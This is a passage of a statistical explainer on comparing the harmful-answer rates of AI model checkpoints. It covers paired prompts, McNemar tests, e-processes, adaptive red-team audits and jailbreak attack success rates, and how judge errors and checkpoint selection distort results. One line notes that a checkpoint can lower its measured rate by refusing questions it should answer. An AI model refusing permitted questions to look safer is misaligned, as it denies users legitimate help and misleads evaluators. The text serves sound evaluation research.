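There is also a limit on how high the correlation can go. If A fails more often than B, some of A's failures can't have a match. The correlation is highest when A fails on every prompt that B fails on, and then it equals √[p_B(1 − p_A) / (p_A(1 − p_B))]. The table compares each design with an equal split of separate prompts:

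| p_A | p_B | Correlation needed | Highest possible | Most that pairing can save | Neyman saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.03 | 0.70 | 66% | 3% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 33% | 12% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 18% | 20% |

When A fails on 2% of prompts and B on 1%, almost any similarity between the checkpoints is enough for pairing to reduce the required budget. At a correlation of 0.3, A fails on about 44% of the prompts that defeat B, and the budget falls from 4,600 answers to about 3,300. If A failed on every prompt that defeats B, about 1,550 answers would be enough. These are large-sample figures, and the exact McNemar test requires somewhat more answers.

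When the two checkpoints' rates are 10% and 1%, pairing cannot match the ideal Neyman split, because it would require a higher correlation between paired outcomes than those rates allow. But the ideal split requires knowing the rates in advance, and adaptive estimates of the split lost power under exact tests. The ideal split's advantage over pairing is at most two points, which is hardly worth the risk of losing power.

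If the two checkpoints' results are uncorrelated, pairing is as precise as an equal split with separate prompts. A negative correlation would make pairing less precise, but with rates of 2% and 1% the correlation can't go below −0.014, so the loss would be small.

Pairing is efficient because answers to the same prompt are correlated, which is also why repeating a prompt is wasteful. If a prompt tends to get the same label from one checkpoint, it will often get that label from a slightly retrained version too. The correlation of 0.171 in *The Granularity Gap* came from pooling answers by eight Gemini variants, so it partly measures agreement between models. A similar correlation for harmful answers would be well above the 0.03 needed for pairing when comparing rates of 2% and 1%.

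### Paired safety comparisons in 2026

Several recent studies use this design. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, tested a way of making mixture-of-experts models cheaper to run. These models send each piece of text through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, and operators can save time by using fewer. The researchers gave 472 harmful requests to each model with its normal number of experts and again with about two thirds of them. An automated judge labelled the answers. These are some of the results when the prompt also told the model not to refuse:

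| Model | Harm rate, all experts | Change with fewer experts, in points | Labels changed by a rerun (to harmful / to safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | +18.4 | 9 / 11 |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | +9.5 | 9 / 12 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | +6.6 | 17 / 19 |
| Ling-lite | 41.7% | +0.8 | 14 / 10 |
| Moonlight | 86.9% | −5.3 | 3 / 5 |

The increases for Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were significant in exact McNemar tests after correction for 21 tests. For Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 answers turned from safe to harmful, and the net change implies that 14 turned from harmful to safe. The correlation between the two versions' answers was therefore about 0.56. With separate prompts for each version, the researchers would have needed about 2.3 times as many answers for the same precision. Neyman allocation would have saved almost no answers, because the two standard deviations are nearly equal.

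Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, studied another shortcut, in which a small model drafts the text and a larger one checks it. Three pairs of models answered 953 prompts with and without the shortcut. Only 2 to 4 prompts per pair changed label, so none of the McNemar tests could have been significant, since even four changes in the same direction give a two-sided p-value of 0.125. The small number of changes is much better evidence that the shortcut is harmless than the nonsignificant tests are. But 485 of the prompts were general-knowledge questions. If all the changes fell on the 468 safety prompts, they would affect at most 0.9% of them for any pair.

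*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) gave the same 600 prompts to six models and compared them with exact McNemar tests. For intervals that pool the models, the researchers resampled whole prompts, keeping the six answers to each prompt together. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues ran the same three benchmarks on 11 models that accept images, with and without tools such as zooming. Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools, by 2.3 to 12.6 points, and the 95% margins were all below 2 points.

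A paired test of the net difference can miss changes that cancel out. SafeStart reports that when Qwen1.5-MoE answered plain requests using fewer experts, its harm rate stayed the same, but 28 answers changed label, some becoming more harmful and others less. Rerunning the original model changed 9 labels.

Cancellation is especially likely when a suite mixes different kinds of harm. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) fine-tuned models to be either subordinate to human authority or virtuous in Aristotle's sense. The subordinate versions were less inclined to endorse statements about seeking power and resisting oversight, but they gave more harmful answers on HarmBench. An evaluator who pooled both sets of questions could find equal numbers of discordant pairs in each direction and report no difference. It is safer to test each kind of harm separately,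 with a correction for multiple tests.

### How much an unchanged model differs from itself

SafeStart's models used greedy decoding, which can give different answers to the same prompt, though it is deterministic in theory. Small rounding differences arise when a graphics processor handles several requests at once, and one changed word can alter the rest of the answer. To measure this variation, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran seven unmodified models four times under each of three kinds of prompt, which gave 84 comparisons of a model with itself. Up to 12.5% of the labels changed, but the net difference never exceeded 2.75 percentage points. The McNemar test was significant at the 5% level in four of the 84 comparisons, almost exactly the number expected by chance.

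The test seems robust to random label changes, which add discordant pairs in both directions and so reduce power without favouring either version. But a single run can be unrepresentative. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a model the researchers added later, all four reruns had lower harm rates than the original run, by 1.5 to 3.6 points, so they compared the reduced model with the average of all five runs instead.

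A change that affects a whole run is more dangerous. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) evaluated the same four checkpoints twice, with one greedy answer to each of 200 prompts. In one run, a checkpoint trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, gave 20 unsafe answers and the baseline gave 14, a difference of +3.0 points. In the other run, the difference was −5.5 points, which made the GRPO checkpoint look safer than the baseline.

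By a rough calculation, even two separate samples of 200 prompts would produce a swing that large only about 3% of the time. Something may therefore have changed between the runs, and a McNemar test on either run alone could not have detected it. Evaluators can guard against this by sending each prompt to both checkpoints in the same session, in random order, and repeating the whole comparison on another day.

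## Stopping early and choosing prompts from earlier results

An exact test of an adaptive comparison needs a complete plan before the first query. Its p-value includes the probabilities of experiments that did not happen, so the evaluator has to know how the rule would have allocated queries after every possible sequence of answers, and when the experiment would have ended. Suppose a red team decides partway through to stop because the last nine harmful answers all came from checkpoint A. No one can calculate the p-value, because there is no way to know how long the team would have continued if the answers had been less striking.

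Evaluations often depart from their plans. A release date moves, or an attacker finds a promising topic and pursues it.

### Looking more than once

If an evaluator computes an ordinary p-value after every batch and stops as soon as it is low enough, each batch adds another chance of a false claim. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials of up to 200 patients per arm in which both treatments succeeded 30% of the time. When they applied a one-sided test at the 2.5% level after every ten patients per arm, 14.8% of the trials led to a false claim that the new treatment was better.

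An exact p-value doesn't correct for stopping early. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) applied Fisher's test after every pair of outcomes from two streams with the same 10% rate, and the false-positive rate rose quickly as the streams grew. An evaluator who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to get a false positive eventually.

The usual remedy in medicine is a group-sequential plan. Researchers decide in advance when to look at the data, and set a stricter cut-off for each look so that the total chance of a false declaration stays at 2.5%. O'Brien–Fleming plans are very strict early on. In Sokolova and Sokolov's version with 20 looks, z must exceed 9.6 at the first look, 3.0 halfway through and 2.15 at the end, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

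Because the last cut-off is only slightly higher than usual, the plan loses little power. For success rates of 30% and 45%, it had 86.1% power, compared with about 88% for a single test at the end, by the large-sample formula. It also stopped after an average of 140 patients per arm instead of 200.

A refinement by Lan and DeMets lets evaluators change when they look at the results, as long as the results don't influence the timing. The cut-offs usually rely on a normal approximation, but an evaluator can build the same planned looks into an exact test. Neither version covers a decision to stop or add queries made after seeing the results.

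### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

E-processes do cover such decisions. One example is the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, before each answer arrives, that A is more harmful than B. The odds are set so that the bettor cannot expect to gain unless B is safer. The bettor's wealth never falls below zero and, if the null hypothesis is true, averages at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops.

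If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that such a bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. Suppose α is 0.05 and the bettor quits on reaching 20. Average final wealth is at most 1, and if more than one run in 20 reached 20, those runs alone would push the average above 1. An evaluator can therefore watch the wealth continuously and declare B safer if the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of making a false claim.

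This is useful when the person running the test wants it to succeed. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a drug developer who chooses the size of each trial and when to give up, while a regulator approves the drug once the accumulated evidence passes a fixed threshold. The regulator's rate of false approvals stays bounded whatever strategy the developer follows. This bound requires the regulator to see every result, because a developer who ran ten separate e-processes and reported only the best would have ten chances of a false approval.

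### A bet for two checkpoints

Suppose a fair coin flip determines which checkpoint gets each query, and the bettor stakes half of the current wealth each time. A harmful answer from A multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a harmful answer from B multiplies it by 0.5, and a harmless answer leaves it unchanged. The bettor's expected wealth stays constant if both checkpoints give harmful answers at the same rate, and falls if B's rate is higher.

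To declare B safer at the 5% level, the evaluator needs a product of at least 20. Eight harmful answers from A and none from B give 1.5⁸ = 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. The last column shows what Fisher's test requires at the same level if the evaluator applies it once, at the end of a large, evenly split test:

| Harmful answers from B | Needed from A, e-process | Needed from A, Fisher's test |
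|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 |

The order of the answers can also matter, because the evaluator may stop at any peak in the wealth. Sokolova and Sokolov re-analysed a 1965 trial of ulcer surgery in which 7 of 100 patients died after one operation and 1 of 100 after each of two others. The records did not give the order of the deaths, so they simulated it. In one comparison, all seven deaths came before the single death, and the wealth peaked at 45.8, above their threshold of 40. In the other, which had the same totals, it peaked at 15.3. Both would have ended at about 12.5 without early stopping. Ville's inequality already accounts for the chance of a favourable order.

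### Choosing the stake

A bettor who stakes everything each time doubles their wealth with each harmful answer from A, so they need only five to pass 20, the same number Fisher's test needs. But a single harmful answer from B takes all their wealth, and they can't bet again.

With an even split and rare harm, wealth grows fastest in the long run when the stake is (p_A − p_B)/(p_A + p_B). The best stake is therefore half if A's rate is three times B's, and a third if the rates are 2% and 1%. If A's rate is only one and a half times B's, half is too much, and a bettor who keeps staking it will lose nearly everything in the long run, even though B is safer.

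In Sokolova and Sokolov's main example, the best fixed stake was 31%, which gave about 72% power, compared with 12% for a 10% stake and 59% for a 50% stake. The false positive rate stayed below 2.5% for every stake, so a poorly chosen stake reduces power but doesn't invalidate the result. The bettor can adjust the stake as results come in, provided each stake is set before the next answer.

### Uneven splits and changing prompts

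If the evaluator sends the next query to A with probability π, and the bettor stakes a share s, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + s(1 − π)/π after a harmful answer from A

1 − s after a harmful answer from B

If A gets 80% of the queries and half the wealth is staked, a harmful answer from A multiplies the wealth by only 1.125, because A was already likely to produce the next harmful answer. If A gets 20%, the same answer multiplies the wealth by 3. Averaged over both checkpoints, the expected change is s(1 − π)(p_A − p_B) times the current wealth. This is never positive when B is at least as harmful as A, so an adaptive rule doesn't need to check separately whether B is worse.

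The evaluator only needs the probability used for each query, and can make up the allocation rule as the test proceeds. But the allocation must be random. If A was certain to get the query, π is 1 and the answer cannot change the wealth, so deterministic play-the-winner produces no evidence of this kind.

An uneven split gains little here either. When the two checkpoints have failure rates of 2% and 1%, wealth grows within half a percent of its fastest possible rate under an even split, and about 4% more slowly under the Neyman split of 58/42.

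The bets also remain valid when the prompts change, because each bet depends only on how the two checkpoints compare at that moment. When attacks improve during the test, both rates rise together and the odds stay fair. In the earlier example, improving attacks often led a score test to declare one of two identical checkpoints safer. A bettor who staked half throughout that example and saw exactly the expected counts would finish with about 0.16.

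This requires the evaluator to choose the prompt before drawing the checkpoint. If earlier results guide the choice of prompts, a wealth of 20 is evidence only that B was safer on at least some of the kinds of prompt the evaluator used, which may not be representative of the pool.

### The price in power

In Sokolova and Sokolov's comparison with 20 looks, the e-process had 72.3% power and the group-sequential plan 86.1%. The gap was about 2 points when the success rates were 10% and 30%, but it reached 24 points at 30% and 40%.

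They also report that the ranking reverses if the trialists look at the data after every pair of patients, with 75% power for the e-process and 10% for the group-sequential plan. The reversal looks like an artefact. Their recalibrated plan still had a 4.3% error rate, and the Wald statistic is erratic after the first few pairs, when its standard error can be zero. Under standard large-sample theory, an O'Brien–Fleming plan with continuous looks needs a final cut-off of only 2.24 and keeps about 86% power. E-processes are useful because they allow unplanned decisions. Frequent looks do not give them more power than a good group-sequential plan.

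For checkpoints with rates of 2% and 1%, a rough calculation gives these figures, with a threshold of 40 to match a 2.5% error rate in one direction:

| Design | Largest number of queries | Power | Average queries used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's test at the end | 4,600 | about 76% | 4,600 |
| E-process | 4,600 | about 64% | fewer than 4,600 |
| E-process | 6,400 | about 80% | about 3,900 |

An evaluator who can accept an occasional long test may therefore prefer the e-process, since it finishes sooner on average when B is twice as safe. If the rates are equal, it will nearly always use all 6,400.

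Sending each prompt to both checkpoints helps here too. The bettor then wins when only A gives a harmful answer and loses when only B does. With separate prompts and no limit on the budget, the bettor needs about 4,300 queries on average to reach 40. Pairing reduces this to about 3,000 queries, counting two per prompt, if the correlation between the checkpoints is 0.3.

Tests that allow early stopping are less efficient partly because their stakes are designed for a game without end. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen, 2026) chooses stakes for a trial with a fixed maximum size. In its example, a bettor has a wealth of 12, needs 20, and has one outcome left to bet on, which at most doubles the stake. The usual stake of 60% could raise the wealth only to 19.2, so the bettor should stake at least two thirds.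 In general, the bettor should take more risk when behind and less when ahead. The paper's designs were competitive with standard ones, but it studied only trials that compare a single treatment with a known success rate.

They also describe a method by Koning and van Meer for turning an ordinary test into an e-process. At any point, the e-process equals the probability under the null hypothesis, given the results so far, that the planned test will end in a declaration, divided by α. This value starts at 1 and finishes at either 0 or 1/α, so a fixed-budget test amounts to one all-or-nothing bet. An evaluator who keeps to the plan loses no power, and one who has to abandon it can carry the current value into a new bet. With two checkpoints, the probability depends on the unknown common rate, so the evaluator would have to use its lowest value over all rates, which may be very conservative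 midway through the experiment. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) proves a broader equivalence between e-value tests and the methods clinical trialists already use to change a design partway through.

### Audits that search for failures

Red-teamers often search a model for any serious weakness by following up whatever worked last time. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) built e-processes for this kind of search. They define a failure mode as a group containing at least a given share of all inputs, such as 5%, on which the model's average score is below a chosen threshold.

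They test two opposed null hypotheses. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means the auditor has found one. The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will settle on failing groups within a budget of m observations, and rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit.

To test the model's null, the auditor picks a group, draws an input from it at random and bets that the model will do badly. If the threshold is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that the accuracy is 50%, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.50/0.15, or 3.3, and a right answer by 0.50/0.85, or 0.59. Three wrong answers in a row are enough to bring the wealth above 20.

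The auditor's null hypothesis takes longer to reject. Zhou and colleagues prove that before observation m, no valid test can have power above its error rate, because the search might still succeed. Passing an audit implies that the model has no failure modes only if the search would eventually find any that existed, so a weak search that finds nothing is little evidence that the model is safe.

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. In the flawed versions of the model, accuracy on chemistry fell below the 85% threshold, to 25–40% in the worst version. Each setting had 100 audits of up to 250 observations each. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could detect it in about 15 to 25 observations. When the auditor had to learn the location, the most successful betting strategy estimated the failure rate along the way and divided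 its stake among different possible starting points, because the early part of a search is mostly exploration. Fixed sampling plans had much less power and often passed the flawed models.

The second experiment audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories with no advance information about which were weak. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

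Both experiments used automated auditors and measured accuracy, so we can only infer that the method would work as well for harmful answers. A human attacker would also have to draw prompts at random from a defined group, because a carefully written jailbreak may succeed every time and still represent far less than 5% of what users send.

### Why a search cannot measure an average

Suppose a checkpoint gives harmful answers half the time on one topic, which makes up 5% of a prompt pool, and never on other topics. Its harmful-output rate over the pool is 2.5%. An attacker who finds the topic after 50 queries and spends the next 150 on it will record about 76 harmful answers in 200, or 38%. Another attacker who misses the topic may record none. Both figures depend mostly on the search, so a difference between two checkpoints measured this way could be due only to the attackers' luck.

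The evaluator can recover the average if they know the probability with which each prompt was chosen. An evaluator who picks prompts on a hunch can't supply these probabilities. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) separates the target distribution, which defines the rate of interest, from the sampling distribution, which determines where the queries go. Each result gets a weight equal to the prompt's share of the target divided by its probability of selection. The weighted average is then correct even if earlier results set those probabilities, as long as every kind of prompt in the target had some chance of selection.

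Large weights also make the evidence grow slowly, because they require small stakes. If the evaluator in the example spends 95% of the queries on the dangerous topic, every result from the rest of the pool gets a weight of 19. The stake has to be small enough that even the worst possible weighted answer can't make the bettor's wealth negative.

Hait's recommended benchmark is to draw prompts from the target distribution without weights. Requiring a separate guarantee for every topic widens the interval for the overall difference. In a simplified case with J equal topics, the interval becomes at least √J times as wide, so at least four times as wide with 16 topics.

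Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested how much careful question selection helps in evaluating one new model on a fixed benchmark. They used older models' results to predict which questions the new model would get right, and chose questions expected to narrow the confidence sequence fastest. A confidence sequence is a range of plausible accuracies that remains valid however often the evaluator checks it.

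Uniform random sampling was hard to beat. Even a selection rule given the true probability of a correct answer to each of 500 questions did much worse than uniform sampling with a simple betting method, because it gave some questions a very low chance of selection. A more elaborate method was less affected by these low chances but more affected by bad predictions. When the rules used predictions instead of true probabilities, none was best across all five kinds of synthetic data, and uniform sampling with the simple betting method was competitive on all of them.

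### Ranking models with chosen prompts

Choosing prompts can help more when the aim is to decide which of two models is better. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) run two e-processes, one betting on each model, and stop when either reaches the threshold. People pick the answer they prefer, and a language model predicts which prompts will produce a clear preference. Weights correct for the selection of prompts, so bad predictions waste queries but don't raise the error rate.

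This method had a modest advantage over uniform sampling, needing fewer judgments in 57% to 59% of trials on three datasets. On one dataset, the margin of error extended almost to 50%. Choosing the prompts with the most uncertain outcomes, a common approach, did worse than uniform sampling on all three datasets and beat it in only 12% of trials on one. For comparing two checkpoints, the most useful prompts would be those that draw a harmful answer from exactly one of them, but these are hard to predict when harm is rare.

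Ranking many models produced much larger savings. A sorting algorithm chose which pairs to compare, and the rankings used between 7% and 22% of the available judgments. Their agreement with people's preferences was within two percentage points of the agreement achieved with all the data. Much of that saving comes from skipping unnecessary pairs, which is impossible with only two checkpoints.

Tolochinsky and colleagues looked for the best of many models differently, by predicting the missing scores from the pattern of results so far and then correcting the predictions with real answers to keep the estimates unbiased. Their method needed up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard bandit method to find the best model 95% of the time. Their error bounds apply at a step fixed in advance, so they don't permit unplanned stopping. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized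 e-Processes* (2026) instead uses e-processes for whole leaderboards, where new models keep being added and there is no natural point for a final analysis.

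## From a lower measured rate to a claim of greater safety

Exact tests and e-processes guard only against differences that arise by chance. They cannot establish that the labels reflect safety, and a bigger query budget doesn't help. With enough queries, any systematic difference in how the evaluator tested or judged the two checkpoints becomes statistically significant.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this argument about attack success rates, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and measure those quantities validly. They give the analogy of a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on the new one. With enough patients, the difference would be statistically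 significant, but nobody would accept it as evidence that the new treatment is better.

### One try against many

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attack methods, which had success rates of 89% and 31% on the same model. The researchers in that comparison judged one answer per request for the method that scored 31%, but for the other they collected 392 answers per request and judged the most promising one. A request with a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries. The gap may therefore be due more to the number of tries than to the method. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated unmodified requests, they got a higher success rate than most of the elaborate methods in another study had reached on the same model, although the two studies used different judges.

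The number of tries can also reverse a comparison of checkpoints. Suppose A always gives a harmful answer to 2% of prompts and never to the others, while B gives a harmful answer to any prompt 1% of the time:

| Checkpoint | Harmful on a single try | Harmful at least once in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% |
| B | 1% | 39.5% |

B is safer if users ask once, but A is much safer if attackers keep trying. The evaluator can legitimately measure either the single-attempt or the repeated-attempt rate, but has to choose one in advance and use it for both checkpoints.

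Scoring a checkpoint by the worst of many answers also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless answer with independent probability f, the chance of at least one false flag in K tries is 1 − (1 − f)^K, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out. With f at 1% and 50 tries, a checkpoint that never gives a harmful answer would still score 39.5%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false flags.

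The attack effort against each checkpoint has to match too. If red-teamers developed their prompts against A, the comparison favours B, which faces only attacks transferred from A.

The prompts themselves can be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten prompts about political activities that another team had written to violate OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that complying with only one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless. On such a suite, a checkpoint can lower its measured rate by refusing questions it should answer.

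### Judge error when harm is rare

Let t be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If the true harmful-output rate is p, then on average

measured rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two systems with the same true rate of 50% can have measured rates of 46% and 60%, even though the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers.

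If t and f are the same for both checkpoints, the measured gap is (t − f) × (p_A − p_B). Equal true rates then give equal measured rates, so an exact test keeps its guarantee and loses only power. With t = 90% and f = 1%, true rates of 2% and 1% give measured rates of 2.8% and 1.9%. Detecting the difference then takes about 4,500 queries per checkpoint instead of 2,300.

The guarantee fails if the judge makes different errors on the two checkpoints. Here is a case in which A and B are equally safe:

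| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful-output rate | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful answers caught | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Measured rate | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Expected flags in 5,000 queries | 70 | 119 |

The measured rate for A is 0.9 × 1% + 0.5% × 0.99 = 1.395%, and the same calculation gives 2.385% for B. With 5,000 queries each, the expected gap is 3.6 standard errors, and the evaluator would falsely declare A safer about 95% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because the judge correctly classifies about 99.4% of A's answers and 98.4% of B's.

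False flags cause most of the error in the comparison because there are 99 harmless answers for every harmful one. If the judge had the same false-flag rate for both checkpoints but caught 90% of A's harmful answers and 80% of B's, the measured rates would differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

Safety training could easily make false flags more common for one checkpoint than the other. A checkpoint that has learned to explain its refusals will discuss dangerous subjects more often than one that refuses in a single sentence, and a judge may flag a response because of its subject. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges frequently mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

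Real judges can be far worse than the one in the example. The set of judge models behind the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, although it was tuned to miss few harms and had the best balance of the candidates tested. With those error rates, a checkpoint with a true rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 38%. Distinguishing a true rate of 2% from one of 1% would take nearly 180,000 queries per checkpoint, even if the judge's error rates were the same for both checkpoints. Answers to jailbreak prompts are unusually hard for both people and models to judge, so these figures are probably close to a worst case.

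### A fixed judge and a changing model

The same judge needs to score both checkpoints, but it may still err at different rates on each. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this problem using coding agents, whose work can be checked by running software tests. Three judge models assessed 20 pairs of versions, mostly successive releases, on 250 programming tasks, for 60 comparisons in total. In eight comparisons, the judge's labels showed a significant improvement that the software tests could not establish. In three others, the judge missed an improvement that the tests detected. The judges also accepted failed work more often when it came from a more capable agent.

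In one of Li's customer-service comparisons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 9 points more often than GPT-4o by the reference measure, but one judge rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better, with an interval that excluded zero. The written policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and replying to the user in the same turn. The judge penalised Claude for often doing both, whereas the reference measure did not account for the rule. The judge was arguably applying the policy correctly, but it was measuring something different from the reference, and the two agents differed in how often they broke the rule.

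Li studied task success, so the direction of these errors may not carry over to harmful answers. But safety training is meant to change how a model responds, and there is no reason to expect a judge's error rates to stay the same after that change.

### Correcting the measured rate

If the evaluator knows t and f, the formula can be turned around:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a subsample with human labels, then reporting an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both those estimates and the measured rate. In the example, using each checkpoint's own error rates gives 1% for both.

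Reusing A's error rates for B saves labelling but can make the comparison less accurate. In the example, it gives B a corrected rate of 2.1%, which widens the false gap from 1.0 to 1.1 points. Li proves that when error rates are borrowed, the part of the error caused by the judge's inconsistency is divided by t − f. This increases the error only slightly if the judge is good, but greatly if the judge is bad. In the coding study, borrowing the old version's error rates raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

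Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but a shared correction made it look 33 points less accurate, with an interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately with the same formula avoided this false conclusion, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler therefore asks evaluators to report the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and to weaken their claims if the rates are poor or differ between models.

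Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each checkpoint requires many human labels when harm is rare. Suppose people label 1,000 harmless answers from each checkpoint in the example. The corrected difference then has a 95% margin of about ±1.1 points, which is too wide to tell 2% from 1%. Judging more answers automatically could reduce the margin only to about ±1.0, because extra automated labels don't reduce the uncertainty in the judge's error rates (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026).

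Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels between the two kinds of answer. With the example's rates, the ideal split is between 20 and 40 harmless answers for every harmful one, but each kind needs enough labels for a usable estimate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

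A remedy that takes less work is to have people check every flagged answer, about 190 out of 10,000 in the example, without knowing which checkpoint wrote it. This removes the false flags and leaves both checkpoints with a confirmed rate of 0.9%. An exact test on the confirmed counts is valid as long as the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from each checkpoint. To check for misses, people can also label a random sample of unflagged answers. If 1,000 from one checkpoint contain no harm, the harmful share of its unflagged answers is probably below 0.3%.

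When people are already labelling a random sample, a weak judge adds little precision. In Li's coding study, combining the judge's labels with a human-style audit of 80 tasks narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5%.

### What a clean result shows

Sometimes neither checkpoint gives any harmful answers. No test can then show a difference, but a clean result still limits how high each rate could be. Kaur works out what 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, can establish about a single model:

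| Suspected rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | How far a clean result shifts the odds towards half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | by a factor of 14 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | by a factor of 1.3 |

If all 520 answers are judged harmless, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 0.64% if the judge catches only 90% of harmful answers. This result is strong evidence against a 1% rate, but the evaluator should expect it even if the model has a 0.1% rate.

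The same calculation shows when this kind of testing stops being useful. After n clean results, the odds of a rate p against a rate of p/2 are multiplied by about e^(−np/2). To halve the odds, np/2 must be at least ln 2, so p must be at least about 1.39/n. Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 trials are feasible, which puts the smallest such rate at about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, even 100,000 clean results would not halve the odds.

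The boundary is valid only if the trials are roughly independent, and trials on 100,000 prompts built from a few hundred templates are not. The scoring rule must also stay fixed, because a stricter judge would count more answers as harmful and could lift a category above the boundary. The 100,000 limit is itself a judgment about how many trials are practical. An automated evaluation could generate a million answers, though writing a million unrelated prompts would be much harder.

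A stronger attack can provide more evidence than a longer test. Kaur considers a red-team campaign that would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. To know those percentages, the evaluator has to try the campaign on models already known to be unsafe and acceptable, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never report doing this. A campaign in which each prompt builds on the last counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

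### Choosing among many checkpoints

A training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and a developer will want to release the one with the lowest measured rate of harmful answers. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true rate of 1% and each answers 500 queries. The best will give between one and two harmful answers on average, for a measured rate of about 0.3%. On fresh queries, its measured rate would average 1%.

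Judge error adds to this, because a checkpoint wins partly by having a style that suits the judge. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) shows that averaging several judges reduces the overstatement of the winner's result but doesn't remove the part caused by biases the judges share.

Testing every candidate also raises the chance of a false claim, as repeated looks at one comparison do. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a developer with 100 candidate models. All were slightly too harmful to release, scoring 2.05 points below the current model when the tolerance was 2 points. A test at the 5% level on 2,048 examples wrongly passed a given candidate less than 4% of the time. But a developer who released any candidate that passed ended up with a harmful one in 97.5% of runs. Dividing the 5% level by the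 number of candidates (a Bonferroni correction) reduced that rate to 3.0%.

The uncorrected figure is close to the worst possible because the simulated candidates were independent and only just past the tolerance. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run behave alike, so their false passes would tend to coincide, which would lower the total risk.

The correction increases the number of queries needed. With 100 checkpoints and a one-sided limit of 2.5%, each test has to use a level of 0.025%. Distinguishing a rate of 2% from 1% then takes about 5,500 queries per checkpoint instead of 2,300. Picking one candidate using development prompts, then testing it once on fresh ones, usually takes fewer queries. Zhang and colleagues also allow the developer to test candidates in an order fixed in advance, each at the full 5% level, as long as testing stops at the first failure. A false release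 then requires the first unsafe candidate in the order to pass, which happens at most 5% of the time.

### When the new checkpoint need only be no worse

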